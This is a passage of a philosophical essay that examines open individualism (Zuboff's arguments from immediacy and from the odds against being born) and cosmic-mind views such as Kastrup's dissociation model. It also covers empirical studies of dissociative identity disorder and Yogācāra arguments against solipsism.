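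Zuboff says this argument only superficially resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. In that puzzle, taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but whether something is a heap, he says, really does depend on how many grains it has. He compares his reasoning to an argument of Newton's. The faster a cannonball leaves the gun, the further away it lands, and at a high enough speed it orbits the earth like the moon. The ball doesn't change from earthly matter into heavenly matter at any speed, so the supposed difference between the two was never real. Zuboff thinks the details of bodies and minds are just as irrelevant to who someone is.

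But the dispute is about whether they are irrelevant. Zuboff admits that after enough small changes a table would be only partly the same table, or there would be no definite answer about whether it was the same one. He treats subjects differently because he takes a subject's presence to be all or nothing. If Parfit was right to reject this, the argument shows only that "Is this still Ben?" has no definite answer at some point in the changes.

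Someone could also accept that questions of personal identity always have a yes-or-no answer and still resist open individualism. Catterson (2008), in *Changing the subject*, defends the simple view of personal identity, which holds that being the same person does not consist in any facts about bodies or memories. He argues that even if we cannot state necessary and sufficient conditions for distinguishing one person from another, it does not follow that there is only one person. On this view, there might be a sharp boundary between Ben and Ada that nobody could detect.

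The fact that Ben could have had an experience also doesn't show that he has it. A passenger could have sat in any seat on a train without sitting in all of them. Zuboff would say that the comparison fails because a passenger exists separately from the seats, whereas there is no Ben separate from the experiences who could occupy one life and not another. In his view, any experience that meets the conditions for being Ben's is Ben's. Whether Ada's ache meets them depends on whether immediacy is enough.

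### Is immediacy enough?

Zuboff observed in the People Who Read People interview that you know which of the world's many conscious beings you are because one being's pains hurt in a way that the others' do not. You don't need to check facts about your parents or your address. He infers that this immediacy is what makes a pain yours and that everything else about you is as inessential as the colour of your shirt. Since all pains are immediate, he concludes that all of them are yours.

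Every pain is "mine" to whoever has it, but there can still be as many subjects as there are people. The word "here" works similarly. I can tell that I am here without looking at a map, and every place is "here" to whoever is in it, but that doesn't make all places the same place.

Mørch considers a version of this objection, that my experiences are present to me and yours are present to you. She asks what this "you" could be. It does not seem to be a body or a set of memories, because you can imagine surviving without them. Hume could not observe a soul when he looked inside himself. She suggests that only a point of view with no features of its own remains. Ada's point of view would then be indistinguishable from Ben's and, on the view Mørch is defending, "the very same".

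That last step is a large one, since two matching ashtrays are also indistinguishable but are still two objects. An open individualist can answer that the ashtrays are in different places and made of different pieces of glass, whereas nothing comparable separates two bare points of view. But one point of view includes an ache that the other lacks. If this difference counts, the two are distinguishable. If it does not, it is unclear why we should say that there is one point of view rather than two.

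Zuboff thinks universalism is true and uses an analogy to explain why people overlook it. In a world with only one red object, people might suppose that nothing could be red without having that object's shape and size. Similarly, he thinks, each of us only ever finds immediacy together with one person's thoughts and memories, so we mistake those thoughts and memories for part of what makes an experience "mine". But if the people in his analogy found a second red object, they would learn only that two things can share a quality, not that the two objects were one. Ada's ache and Ben's comfort could likewise share the quality of immediacy and have different subjects.

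Zuboff says that any being with immediate experience "has everything it takes to be you", without identifying the subject with the quality itself. His claim would close the gap, but a closed individualist has no reason to accept it unless the thought experiments have already ruled out every other way of telling subjects apart.

### The odds against being born

Zuboff's best-known argument relies on the odds against a person's conception rather than on imaginary surgery. He puts the number of sperm cells competing at each conception at 200,000,000. On the ordinary view, Ben would never have existed if a different one had reached the egg, and the same is true of his mother and father. The odds against all three being conceived were therefore 200,000,000 cubed, or 8 × 10²⁴, to one. Including his four grandparents raises them to about 1.3 × 10⁵⁸ to one. If universalism is true, Ben would have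 existed whichever sperm cells had reached the eggs.

Zuboff illustrates the reasoning with a hotel of countless rooms, each with a drugged sleeper in it. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. In the easy game, they wake everybody. You wake up and do not know which game they played. You should conclude that they played the easy game, because you were certain to wake in that one and had almost no chance of waking in the hard one.

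He meant the odds in the hotel to match those for the three conceptions, but 75 tosses give only about 3.8 × 10²² possible results, and he would need about 83 tosses to match them. This doesn't affect the reasoning, and in the 2026 interview he used a thousand tosses.

If the argument works at all, it can overcome even extreme initial disbelief. Ben updates his odds by multiplying them by how much more probable his existence is on universalism than on the ordinary view. If he starts out giving universalism one chance in a trillion trillion, multiplying by 8 × 10²⁴ gives odds of about eight to one in its favour, even before he considers his grandparents. To resist the argument, he has to deny that the ordinary view makes his existence so improbable.

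Only Ben can use his existence in this way. A visitor to the hotel who chooses a room at random and finds the person in it awake should also infer that the organisers played the easy game. But if the organisers always take visitors to somebody who is awake, the visitor learns nothing about the game. The visitor can still agree that the person in the room is right to draw the inference. Ben is in this second visitor's position when he meets Ada, because he could only have met people who were born. Zuboff therefore calls the inference "egocentric".

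Zuboff's argument is also peculiar in that once you accept universalism, you can no longer infer from waking which game the organisers played, because you would be every waker in either game. He says this does not undermine his case, since he assumes the ordinary view only to show that it makes one's own existence incredible. That is fair, as anyone may assume an opponent's view to refute it.

The hotel example has only two possibilities, but there are more than two theories of who Ben is. Perhaps he would still have existed if a different sperm cell had fertilised the same egg. This would remove one factor of 200,000,000 from the odds without making him identical to Ada. Zuboff could reply that the remaining odds are still very low, but a closed individualist could loosen the requirements on Ben's ancestry too.

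### Someone was bound to be lucky

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who created Closer To Truth, put a natural objection to Zuboff. An enormous number of possible individuals never existed, and only those who did can wonder why they were so lucky. This is a selection effect, like the one that guarantees everyone who answers a phone survey has a phone. Kuhn endorsed the objection but admitted he was not comfortable with it.

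Zuboff answered that a selection effect explains why somebody exists but not why you do, since the lucky person would far more probably have been someone else. You could make the inference only if you existed, but since you do exist, that is no reason to distrust it. In the hotel, only people who are awake can reason about the game, but that doesn't make their reasoning less reliable.

He is right about the hotel, as Leslie was about the prisoner and the firing squad. But both examples begin with somebody who already exists. The sleepers are in their beds before the first toss, and each might sleep forever. Before Ben's conception, there was no Ben for whom things might have gone badly. Zuboff sometimes talks as if there were, as when he told People Who Read People that if another sperm cell had won, "you would never have escaped the abyss".

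In *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, a defender of his argument asks why you are among the people who were born, when most potential people never were. In that version, the hotel has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rooms, and a thousand coin tosses pick the one room whose occupant will wake. But potential people, unlike the hotel's occupants, do not already exist. On the ordinary view, if Ben's parents had conceived a different child, there would have been no Ben who missed out on being born.

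Zuboff needs to claim only that Ben might not have existed, which is true, and that Ben's existence was improbable beforehand. He does not need to believe in waiting souls. But improbable things happen all the time without being evidence of anything. The order of a shuffled pack of cards had about one chance in 8 × 10⁶⁷ of coming up, yet it would be suspicious only if somebody had named it in advance.

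Zuboff makes the same point about roulette and calls ignoring it "the fallacy of the false coincidence". A winning number is a coincidence only if something other than its winning has singled it out, such as a player's bet. He thinks I am singled out for myself in this way, because I must be myself whether I win or lose. But a gambler who loses still exists, whereas nobody would have been Ben if his parents had conceived somebody else. It is therefore doubtful that anything singled Ben out apart from his being conceived.

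### Which fact is the evidence?

As with Ben's own consciousness, much depends on how we describe the evidence. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2021 that if the past is infinite and each of us can live only once, there was no chance that we would be alive now, so the fact that we are is evidence that people can live again. *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, a reply to Huemer, discusses an example with coins. If the evidence is that this particular coin came up heads ten times in a row, its probability was 1 in 1,024 however many other coins there were, but if the evidence is only that some coin did so, its probability rises with the number of coins.

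Two descriptions of Ben's evidence are relevant to Zuboff's argument. The table gives the probability of each under the three views of personal identity, assuming that conscious life was going to develop somehow.

| Ben's evidence | Closed individualism | Open individualism | Empty individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody exists who is asking this question | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
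| This particular subject exists | 1 in 8 × 10²⁴ or less | close to 1 | lower still, if each moment has its own subject |

Zuboff has to insist on the second description, which is tempting because Ben knows that he himself exists, not only that somebody does. But if "I" refers to whoever is thinking it, "I exist" would have been just as true if anyone else had thought it, so Ben's thinking it truly does not distinguish the three views.

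Some philosophers think that people can draw surprising conclusions from their own existence. According to Closer To Truth's *Arnold Zuboff*, Zuboff was also the first to formulate the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first awakening. "Thirders" say that whenever she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. Jäger argues in *Immortal Beauty* that if thirders are right, people would in some cases have strong evidence that they will be reincarnated, though he rejects Huemer's own argument. This gives some support for taking egocentric evidence seriously, but a closed individualist can believe in reincarnation too, since Ben might live many lives without ever living Ada's.

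### Does empty individualism remove the coincidence as well?

Zuboff told People Who Read People that the Buddhist belief in momentary selves makes Ben's existence more extraordinary, though it seems that nothing extraordinary had to happen if there is no lasting Ben. He argued that a self that lasts only an instant, and would have been a different self if its experience had differed at all, must meet even narrower conditions than a self that lasts a lifetime.

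This is a good reply to anyone who thinks each moment of experience has its own subject, with its own identity. But an empty individualist can say that there are only experiences and that it makes no sense to ask whether an experience could have had another owner. On that version, nobody had to win a lottery, and the second row of the table does not apply. Ben's birth was unlikely in the same sense as the formation of a particular snowflake.

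Zuboff's argument therefore counts, at most, against closed individualism, and does not favor either of its rivals, open and empty individualism. Some people accept both rivals because they think the two describe the same facts and differ only in how they use the words "same person". Empty individualists already accept that all the experiences occur and are all immediate, so an open individualist who thinks the disagreement is about more than words has to explain what it adds to say that one subject has them all.

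### Why there are laws that permit life

Zuboff thinks open individualism also helps explain why the laws of physics permit life. Gravity is about 10⁴² times weaker than electromagnetism, and a fairly small change in either force would have made life impossible. In 1968, while still a student, he reasoned that there must be many universes with different laws, some of which happen to permit life, and that we naturally observe one of those.

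In 1974 the logician Robert Stalnaker heard him give this argument and objected that someone who survives a long game of Russian roulette cannot infer that many other people have been playing. Other games make it more likely that someone survives, but they don't change this player's chances. Goff's *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* examines the same kind of mistake, known as the inverse gambler's fallacy, in more recent arguments for many universes.

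Zuboff eventually agreed with Stalnaker, but in 1981 he decided that the objection was really an argument for universalism. He reasoned that other universes help a great deal if I am present wherever there is consciousness, but not if I belong to only one of them. He concluded that physicists can explain the laws of nature by appeal to many universes only if they also accept that there is a single subject.

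This argument has the same weakness as the argument from conception. It assumes that I could have been assigned to a lifeless universe and was lucky to avoid it. But nobody is ever in a lifeless universe, so it is hard to see who could have been assigned to one. Zuboff's combined view also requires that other universes exist, which is a separate and uncertain hypothesis.

### Can anyone count subjects?

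Thomson (2008), in *Counting subjects*, accepts part of Kolak's case but rejects his conclusion. Kolak distinguished the human individual, who has a particular body and history, from the "subject-in-itself", and argued that there is only one subject-in-itself. Thomson thinks Kolak's arguments show instead that the subject-in-itself cannot be counted. He compares it to Kant's transcendental unity of apperception, roughly the fact that I must be able to attach "I think" to any thought of mine. This is a formal feature of experience, not an object or substance. Thomson argues that Kolak can treat the subject as an entity only by relying on a strong and less plausible interpretation of Kant.

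If Thomson is right, the failure of every attempt to distinguish two subjects does not show that there is only one. Strawson raised the same difficulty with his argument about the thousand souls.

This problem may be less serious for Zuboff than for Kolak. In the People Who Read People interview, Zuboff said that the number of persons was not what mattered to him. Even if there were only one person, it would be a further question why that person was me. He wants to establish that Ada's ache is mine, and perhaps he can do that without counting persons. Similarly, we can ask whether the water in a glass is the same water that was in the jug without asking how many waters there are.

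But we know what makes the water in the glass the same water that was in the jug, because we could follow it from one to the other. There is nothing to follow from Ben to Ada. Zuboff can say only that Ada's experience is immediate, as Ben's is, which closed and empty individualists already believe.

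## One cosmic mind appearing as many minds

If Zuboff is right, the world contains the same brains, bodies and experiences we thought it did, and we were wrong only about who has the experiences. The cosmic mind view changes what the world is made of. It holds that one universal consciousness is basic and that Ada, Ben and even the drill next door depend on it. Unlike Zuboff, its defenders therefore have to explain how one mind gives rise to many minds that cannot feel each other's toothaches.

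A person can hold either view without the other, and some people hold both. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, for example, believes in a cosmic mind, and Mørch, in an essay in Nautilus, also names him with Zuboff and Kolak as a defender of a shared self.

### One intellect for everybody

In his long commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Averroes argued that human beings share only one part of the mind, the intellect. Suppose Ada teaches Ben a theorem about triangles. If Ben had his own intellect, tied to his body, whatever it received would be a particular thing, like his toothache, rather than a universal truth. And if Ada and Ben had two separate thoughts, something common to both would have to make them thoughts of the same theorem. Grasping that common thing would take a further thought, which would raise the same problem. Averroes concluded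 that a single intellect, separate from every body, receives the theorem once.

Averroes believed that all people share one intellect, which does the thinking, but that each person has their own experiences. He held that sensation, imagination and memory belong to individual bodies, so Ada's toothache is hers alone. In his view, each person supplies images that the intellect works on, such as Ada's memory of a triangle on a blackboard.

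Thomas Aquinas attacked this doctrine in *On the Unity of the Intellect* (1270). He argued that Averroes could not explain the fact that this individual human being thinks. When someone looks at a painted wall, the wall supplies the colour but does not see. If Ada merely supplies images to a separate intellect, she is like the wall, and the intellect does the thinking. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas added that a man who touches two things with his two hands is one toucher, though he performs two acts of touching. So if one intellect uses both Ada and Ben as its instruments, there is at most one thinker.

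An open individualist could accept Aquinas's inference that one mind means one thinker, and say that Ada and Ben are both that thinker. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks Ada is something less than the universal mind. They must either explain how a universal mind made a second thinker or accept that Ada does not think at all.

### From my own will to one will

In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Arthur Schopenhauer started from the observation that each of us knows our own body in two ways. When Ben raises his arm, he sees it go up, as he might see a lever go up, but he also knows the movement from within as an act of will. He knows every other object only from outside. Either his body is the only object with an inner side, or other objects have one too.

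Schopenhauer called the first option theoretical egoism, now known as solipsism. He admitted that no proof could refute it, but he thought that anyone who seriously believed it belonged in a madhouse and needed a cure rather than an argument. He compared it to a small border fortress that nobody can capture but whose garrison can never get out, so an army can safely march past it.

He then reasoned by analogy from his own case, as Mill later did, but went much further, attributing will to other people, to animals and plants, and finally to falling stones and magnets. Schopenhauer meant that the force we observe in a stone from outside has the same inner nature as our own striving, not that the stone has wishes or feelings. Even so, one human body is a poor basis for conclusions about stones, and the reasons for thinking it typical of human bodies, such as shared ancestry, do not apply to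 stones.

Schopenhauer used an idea from Kant to get from will in everything to a single will. Things can be many only by being in different places or at different times, and space and time belong to how things appear to us, not to how they are in themselves. So the will, as it is in itself, is not many. Schopenhauer said that it is not one in the way a single object is one either, because number does not apply to it. But then "one" describes it no better than "many", which is the difficulty Thomson raised for Kolak's subject. The will is also blind, and becomes conscious only in creatures with brains. Schopenhauer's view therefore resembles the cosmic mind view in structure but lacks a cosmic consciousness.

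### Many minds and one world

Schrödinger, who admired Schopenhauer, reached his conclusion from a puzzle he called an arithmetical paradox. In *Mind and Matter* (1958), he argued that each of us builds the world we know from our own perceptions. There are many perceivers, so there ought to be many worlds. Yet Ada and Ben hear one drill and agree about when it stops.

Schrödinger saw two ways to explain how separate minds experience the same world. Leibniz had supposed that each mind is a closed world with no windows, and that these worlds agree because of a harmony established in advance. Schrödinger called this doctrine fearful. He preferred the answer he found in the Upanishads, that there only appear to be many minds and there is really one. He also pointed out that nobody has ever experienced consciousness in the plural.

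Most people would choose a third answer, that a single drill outside both minds causes both perceptions. Schrödinger's puzzle is a problem only for those who think the drill itself is constructed from perceptions. Even for them, having one mind doesn't explain why the perceptions agree. One person can dream of a drill on Monday and a violin on Tuesday, so two streams of experience can belong to the same mind without matching, and something still has to coordinate them. Consciousness would also seem singular to each of us however many subjects there were, because no one's experience would include a second consciousness.

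### Dissociation on a cosmic scale

Kastrup tries to explain both what coordinates the streams and what separates them. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, he argues that only cosmic consciousness exists, and that the physical world is how its thoughts appear to living beings (Kastrup, 2018). On this view, Ada and Ben hear the same drill because the same thoughts surround them both, as one ocean surrounds many islands.

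To explain why Ada and Ben are separate at all, he turns to psychiatry. People with dissociative identity disorder, once called multiple personality disorder, seem to have several identities, or "alters", which often report no memory of what the others did. Kastrup suggests that every living organism is an alter of cosmic consciousness. His model works as follows:

1. Draw each experience as a dot, and draw an arrow from one dot to another when the first experience can evoke the second, as a smell evokes a memory.
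2. In an integrated mind, chains of arrows lead from any dot to any other.
3. Dissociation removes arrows until one cluster of dots is cut off. That cluster is an alter.
4. Experiences outside the cluster can no longer evoke those inside it, but they can still press on its boundary. The alter experiences this pressure as perception.
5. Other alters press on the boundary too, and the result looks like a living body.

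On this account, Ada's body is what her inner life looks like to Ben. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), Kastrup describes the skin and sense organs as the visible form of the boundary between an alter and its surroundings.

Kastrup argues for drawing the boundary there. We can decide by convention whether a handle is part of a mug, but Ben cannot decide that the waiting-room chair is part of his body. He feels a touch on his arm but not one on the chair, and he can move only the arm just by intending to. Kastrup extends the point to everything that metabolises, including plants and amoebae. Some amoebae build vase-shaped shells from grains of sand, which he takes as a sign of inner life. He excludes robots, which he says only simulate the behaviour of living things.

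But metabolism seems a poor guide to the number of minds. A white blood cell metabolises and hunts bacteria much as an amoeba hunts its food. If the amoeba is an alter, there is good reason to count the blood cell as one too, and Ben would then contain many alters as well as being one. Kastrup would then have to explain how small subjects fit inside larger ones, which he wanted to avoid.

He prefers this picture to ordinary physics mainly because he thinks it assumes less. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism*, Kastrup (2017) compares himself to someone who infers that the Earth continues beyond the horizon. Because nobody observes anything except through experience, he says, a physicalist is inferring a second, shadowy Earth of a different kind. He has a reasonable case that his view needs fewer kinds of thing. But he also has to assume that mental activity can occur without a brain, that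 it follows the exact regularities physicists have discovered, and that something caused it to dissociate. It is hard to say whether he assumes less overall.

### Points of view that exclude each other

Philosophers known as panpsychists think that even particles have simple experiences, so they have to explain how tiny subjects combine into a human one. William James illustrated the difficulty in 1890 by imagining twelve men crowded together, each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody thinks the whole sentence.

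Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the basic conscious thing. They face James's difficulty in reverse, which philosophers call the decombination problem. They must explain how a single mind that thinks a whole sentence could contain twelve thinkers who each know one word and are unaware of the rest. Miller argues in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* that this problem is equivalent to the combination problem, because both require one subject to be part of another.

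The philosopher Sam Coleman stated the difficulty most exactly in 2014. He defined a subject as "a point of view annexed to a private qualitative field", meaning a range of experience that nobody else has directly. His target was panpsychism, and his example was a subject that sees only red and another that sees only blue. If they combine into a subject that sees purple, neither of the original points of view has survived. Applied to a cosmic mind, the argument runs:

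1. Ada's point of view includes an ache and excludes Ben's comfort, while Ben's includes the comfort and excludes the ache.
2. If the cosmic mind is one subject with one point of view, and it has all their experiences, its point of view includes both the ache and the comfort.
3. If Ada's and Ben's points of view are parts of that point of view, they must survive in it as they are.
4. So it would have to exclude the comfort, as Ada's does, and also include it.
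5. That is impossible, so either their points of view are not parts of the cosmic mind's, or the cosmic mind does not have a single point of view.

Coleman's argument seems strong against a cosmic mind that experiences everything together, even though someone might object to its third step. Ada feels an ache, but she does not feel the absence of Ben's comfort, so perhaps a larger mind that also felt comfortable could have exactly the same ache. This may be possible for some experiences, though an ache often feels different when something pleasant accompanies it. But even if the larger mind had the same ache, it would not have Ada's point of view, from which the ache appeared and Ben's comfort did not.

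The objection is much weaker against a mind that does not have its experiences jointly. Open individualists avoid it because they claim only that one subject has both Ada's ache and Ben's comfort, not that anyone has them jointly. Kastrup's model avoids it in the same way, since no chain of arrows joins the two experiences, but he then has to explain why the separate clusters make up one mind.

He answers that they share a medium. In his view, an experience is something cosmic consciousness does, as a dance is something a dancer does. An alter is like a set of database entries that have lost their index, so that they are still in the database but no search will find them. Yet one database can hold the records of two rival companies, so being made of the same consciousness does not show that Ada and Ben are one subject.

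Kastrup has counted subjects in two ways. In *The heart of the matter*, Kastrup (2015) argues for "a single subject" and says that dissociation explains why there appear to be many. In the 2018 paper, he writes that "different alters are different subjects", but adds that their basic sense of being an "I" belongs to cosmic consciousness itself. He might mean the medium when he counts one subject and points of view when he counts many. If so, the model explains how there can be many points of view, but the claim that one subject has them all still needs an argument of the kind Zuboff offers.

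### What patients with several identities can tell us

Kastrup relies heavily on dissociation because it seems to actually happen. His most striking example is a German woman whom doctors had diagnosed as blind from brain damage. *Sight and blindness in the same person* (Strasburger and Waldvogel, 2015) reports that after 15 years she began to regain her sight during psychotherapy, at first in only a few of her identities. She could switch between sighted and blind states within seconds. Electrodes recorded normal responses to visual patterns when a sighted identity was present and none when a blind one was.

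*Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, 2010), an earlier report on the same patient, includes brain scans. Activity in the thalamus and the primary visual cortex was normal in the sighted state and absent in the blind one. The researchers concluded that her brain was blocking visual signals at an early stage.

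This is good evidence that she was not lying about what she saw, but it comes from one patient. Neuroskeptic, in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, notes that an experienced tester checked that she was looking at the patterns, but that she could have defocused her eyes without the tester noticing. The blur would need to have been extreme, because the patterns were large and bright. She may also be very unusual. The NESS's *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (2026) cites a 2001 study of 72 people with psychological blindness, all of whom had normal electrical responses.

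A more basic problem with using the case as a model of Ada and Ben is that the woman's blind and sighted states alternated. A single subject could be blind at one time and sighted at another, so the alternation does not show that there were ever two subjects. Kastrup needs alters that are conscious at the same time. For evidence of them, he relies on older case histories, such as that of Morton Prince's patient "Miss Beauchamp", one of whose identities reportedly remained active while another was in control. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters that compete for control of the body and play tricks on one another. But an alter that says it was awake all along could be constructing the memory afterwards. The case of Janet's patient Lucie, whose hand wrote answers while she was talking to someone else, is closer to what Kastrup needs.

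Kastrup also cites *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues, 2014), a brain-imaging study. Patients rested in the scanner, first as an identity that managed daily life and then as one that held traumatic memories. The final analysis covered 11 patients and 12 actors, who imitated both kinds of identity. Blood flow in the patients' brains differed between the two identities, and the actors did not reproduce the pattern.

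The result suggests that the patients were not acting. But the groups were small, and the researchers did not correct some of their statistical tests for the many brain locations they compared. Everyone also rested as the everyday identity first, so the passage of time may have contributed to the differences. As with the blind patient, each scan recorded only one identity at a time.

Other experiments count against the idea that alters are completely separate from each other. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested identities that claimed not to know certain personal details about another identity, such as a favourite food. Participants memorised three words and then pressed "yes" when one of them appeared and "no" for any other word. People are slower to press "no" when a word means something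 to them.

| Group | Irrelevant words | The other identity's details | The tested identity's own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 patients | 462 ms | 487 ms | 491 ms |
| 23 actors simulating the disorder | 471 ms | 497 ms | 525 ms |
| 27 other volunteers | 449 ms | 452 ms (irrelevant words for them) | 480 ms |

The patients slowed down almost as much for the details they claimed not to know as for their own. Huntjens and her colleagues concluded that the information had passed between identities. The patients had been in treatment for almost nine years on average, which might have weakened the barriers between their identities.

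Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found something similar with 12 patients. One identity heard a story about an afternoon at home and another heard one about feeding ducks in a park. Each said it had no memory of the other's story. But when the patients were asked to pick out sentences from the stories, they recognised more of the other identity's story than did people who had never heard it or actors faking amnesia. The researchers suggest the amnesia may be more perceived than real.

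Kastrup allows dissociated experiences to influence each other, so slower reactions are consistent with his view. Recognition is harder to explain, since it looks like the kind of access that dissociation is supposed to remove. Ben never recognises sentences from a story that only Ada has heard. These patients' identities seem much less separate than two people are.

*Looking back, looking forward, and the "tyrant in me"* (Kastrup, 2018) quotes a simpler objection from the philosopher Peter Hankins: if dissociation in the cosmic mind produces bodies, why doesn't each of a patient's alters get a new body? A possible answer in *The Universe in Consciousness* is that a patient's alters do have a visible appearance, their patterns of brain activity, and that living bodies are the corresponding appearance of cosmic alters. This makes the comparison consistent but looser. The disorder occurs in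 a person who already has a brain, a childhood and usually a history of trauma, and nobody has observed dissociation in anything else.

### Other ways to get many minds from one

Itay Shani, whose 2015 paper Kastrup takes as his starting point, compares individual subjects to vortices in an ocean of consciousness. Experience becomes more intense and more narrowly focused in certain places, until a small self forms there, absorbed in its own concerns and unaware of the ocean. Shani thinks this happens first at the level of particles and that the resulting subjects then combine to form people. Kastrup objects that focus does not create a barrier, since he can still see the edges of his visual field while he concentrates on the words he is typing. This criticism is fair, and it leaves Shani without a clear account of why Ben does not feel Ada's ache. But Shani clearly holds that Ben is one of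 many subjects, since he calls even the simplest vortices "veritable subjects".

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Philip Goff proposes "hybrid cosmopsychism", according to which subjects are strongly emergent but the qualities they experience are only weakly emergent. Nobody could work out from the facts about the universe's own consciousness that Ada would exist as a subject, but the painfulness of her ache comes from qualities that were already there. This allows Ada to be a real subject in addition to the cosmos, but it also means accepting a law of nature that produces new subjects, with no deeper explanation of why it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism*, such views are less exposed to the problem because they do not say that some subjects make up another.

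According to *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, Miri Albahari's "perennialism", which draws on Advaita Vedanta, keeps a cosmic consciousness but denies that there are any subjects at the fundamental level. Coleman's argument then does not apply, because a consciousness without a point of view cannot have one that conflicts with Ada's. Perennialism also changes the question about solipsism, since there would be no fundamental subject who could be alone. But many philosophers, including Kastrup, think that an experience by definition has an experiencer. Albahari has to explain what a consciousness that belongs to nobody could be, and how points of view arise from something that has none.

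### Kastrup's answer to the charge of solipsism

The Canadian writer and filmmaker Jean-François Martel pressed the charge of solipsism on Kastrup in 2015. Their argument began with four statements:

1. My conscious perceptions exist.
2. The conscious perceptions of other living beings exist.
3. Some things exist outside conscious perception.
4. Those things produce conscious perception.

Kastrup says that a solipsist accepts only the first statement, an idealist accepts the first two and a materialist accepts all four. Martel asked how anyone could accept the second and reject the third, since other people must exist outside me. Kastrup replied that they exist outside my stream of experience but not outside consciousness. This seems right, because Ada's ache can be real and inaccessible to Ben even if the world contains nothing but experiences.

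Martel still objected that an idealist who trusts only what is directly given should stop at his own stream of consciousness, since he has to infer everyone else's. He said Kastrup avoids this by projecting the solipsist's lonely subject onto the universe, and called the result "Cosmic Solipsism". Kastrup replied that idealism is not solipsism, because a solipsist denies that other living beings are conscious and an idealist does not. Two years later, he wrote that under idealism "there is something it is like to be other living creatures". Mørch's *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023) uses "solipsism" in the same sense as Kastrup.

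Kastrup also argues that solipsism explains things too easily. If a solipsist is asked why he can't change the laws of nature, why others describe the same world or why experience depends on the brain, he can say that he happens to be dreaming it that way. An idealist who believes in other people has to find real explanations, and Kastrup thinks his own theory should be rejected if it cannot provide them.

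Hankins wondered, in Conscious Entities' *Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), why a mind that has lost its links with the rest of the cosmos would not become a solipsist itself. Kastrup's model does let Ben perceive Ada, because her experiences affect what presses on his boundary. But Ben would have the same perceptions if her body were only an appearance of the cosmic mind, with no alter behind it. To rule this out, Kastrup points to the resemblance between other creatures' behaviour and our own. This is the argument from analogy again, so belief in a cosmic mind gives Ben no new evidence that Ada is conscious.

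Kastrup's replies show that he is not a solipsist about experiences. But Martel's complaint was about the lonely subject, and whether Kastrup answers it depends on which of his descriptions we accept. If different alters are different subjects, Ada has her own ache. If there is only one subject, it has both Ada's ache and Ben's comfort, and no one else has any experiences.

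## Buddhist and Vedantic arguments about other minds and one self

Martel's objection to Kastrup, that a consistent idealist should be a solipsist, is an old one in India. Buddhists of the Yogācāra school, which formed around the fourth and fifth centuries, taught that the things we seem to perceive around us are only appearances in the mind. Their realist opponents asked what other people could be on this view. In the eleventh century, a philosopher of the same school concluded that ultimately there are no other minds.

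Yogācāra philosophers did not believe in a cosmic mind, and like other Buddhists they denied that a person has a lasting self. They thought of a person as a stream of momentary experiences, each of which helps to cause the next. Their question about other minds was therefore whether other streams exist.

### Why other people are a problem for Buddhist idealists

Vasubandhu, one of the school's founders, defended its central doctrine in his *Twenty Verses*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Yogācāra* (2024), he had to explain how several people can perceive the same thing at the same place and time if nothing outside them causes it. He pointed to hungry ghosts and beings in hell, who were thought to share gruesome visions of things that are not there. He also argued from simplicity. His opponents believed that a sinner's past deeds produce physical guardians who torment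 the sinner in hell. Vasubandhu asked why the deeds should not produce the torment directly.

The same reasoning seems to undermine Ben's belief in Ada's stream, since he can explain her groans as appearances in his own. A Yogācāra philosopher can answer that simplicity favours fewer kinds of thing, not fewer things. Ada's stream would be one more thing of a kind that Ben already accepts, whereas a physical drill would be a new kind. This makes other streams an acceptable hypothesis, but Ben still needs evidence that there are any.

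The school could not easily deny that other people exist, because it belonged to the Mahāyāna, a wider Buddhist movement whose followers aim to free all sentient beings from suffering. Vasubandhu held that minds can harm and even kill one another directly, without acting through bodies. This would explain how Ada's mind might affect Ben's, but not how Ben could know that she has one.

### Dharmakīrti's proof of other streams

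Dharmakīrti took up this question in the seventh century in a separate treatise, which now survives only in Tibetan. In *Ratnakīrti and the Extent of Inner Space* (2019), Sonam Kachru calls him the first philosopher in any tradition to recognise explicitly that solipsism threatens our knowledge of others. The proof can be set out in five steps:

1. When I speak or move deliberately, an intention of mine comes first, and when I have no such intention, I do not act.
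2. So actions of this kind come from intentions.
3. I also perceive actions of this kind that no intention of mine preceded. If I had had the intention, I would have been aware of it.
4. So an intention outside my stream caused them.
5. So there is at least one other stream.

Ben hears the words "My tooth is killing me" and finds that he didn't intend to say them. He concludes that somebody else did.

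A realist might object that idealists cannot use this argument, since they do not believe in the moving bodies it starts from. Dharmakīrti replied that realists do not start from bodies either. If the mere existence of an action revealed the mind behind it, everyone would know about every mind in the world. Ben learns about Ada's mind only if he perceives what she does, so realists and idealists both start from how her actions appear to him.

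Dharmakīrti is right that the realist and the idealist have the same evidence. But a realist can explain how Ada's intention reaches Ben, by way of her vocal cords, the air and his ears. An idealist has to say that one mental stream affects another directly, and that both contain matching appearances of the same drill. Dharmakīrti thought matching causes were enough to explain the match. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, discusses Dharmakīrti's example of two people with the same eye disease who both see two moons. They agree about a second moon that doesn't exist because their eyes have the same defect. Henkel notes that the example is not ideal, because both people are looking at one real moon.

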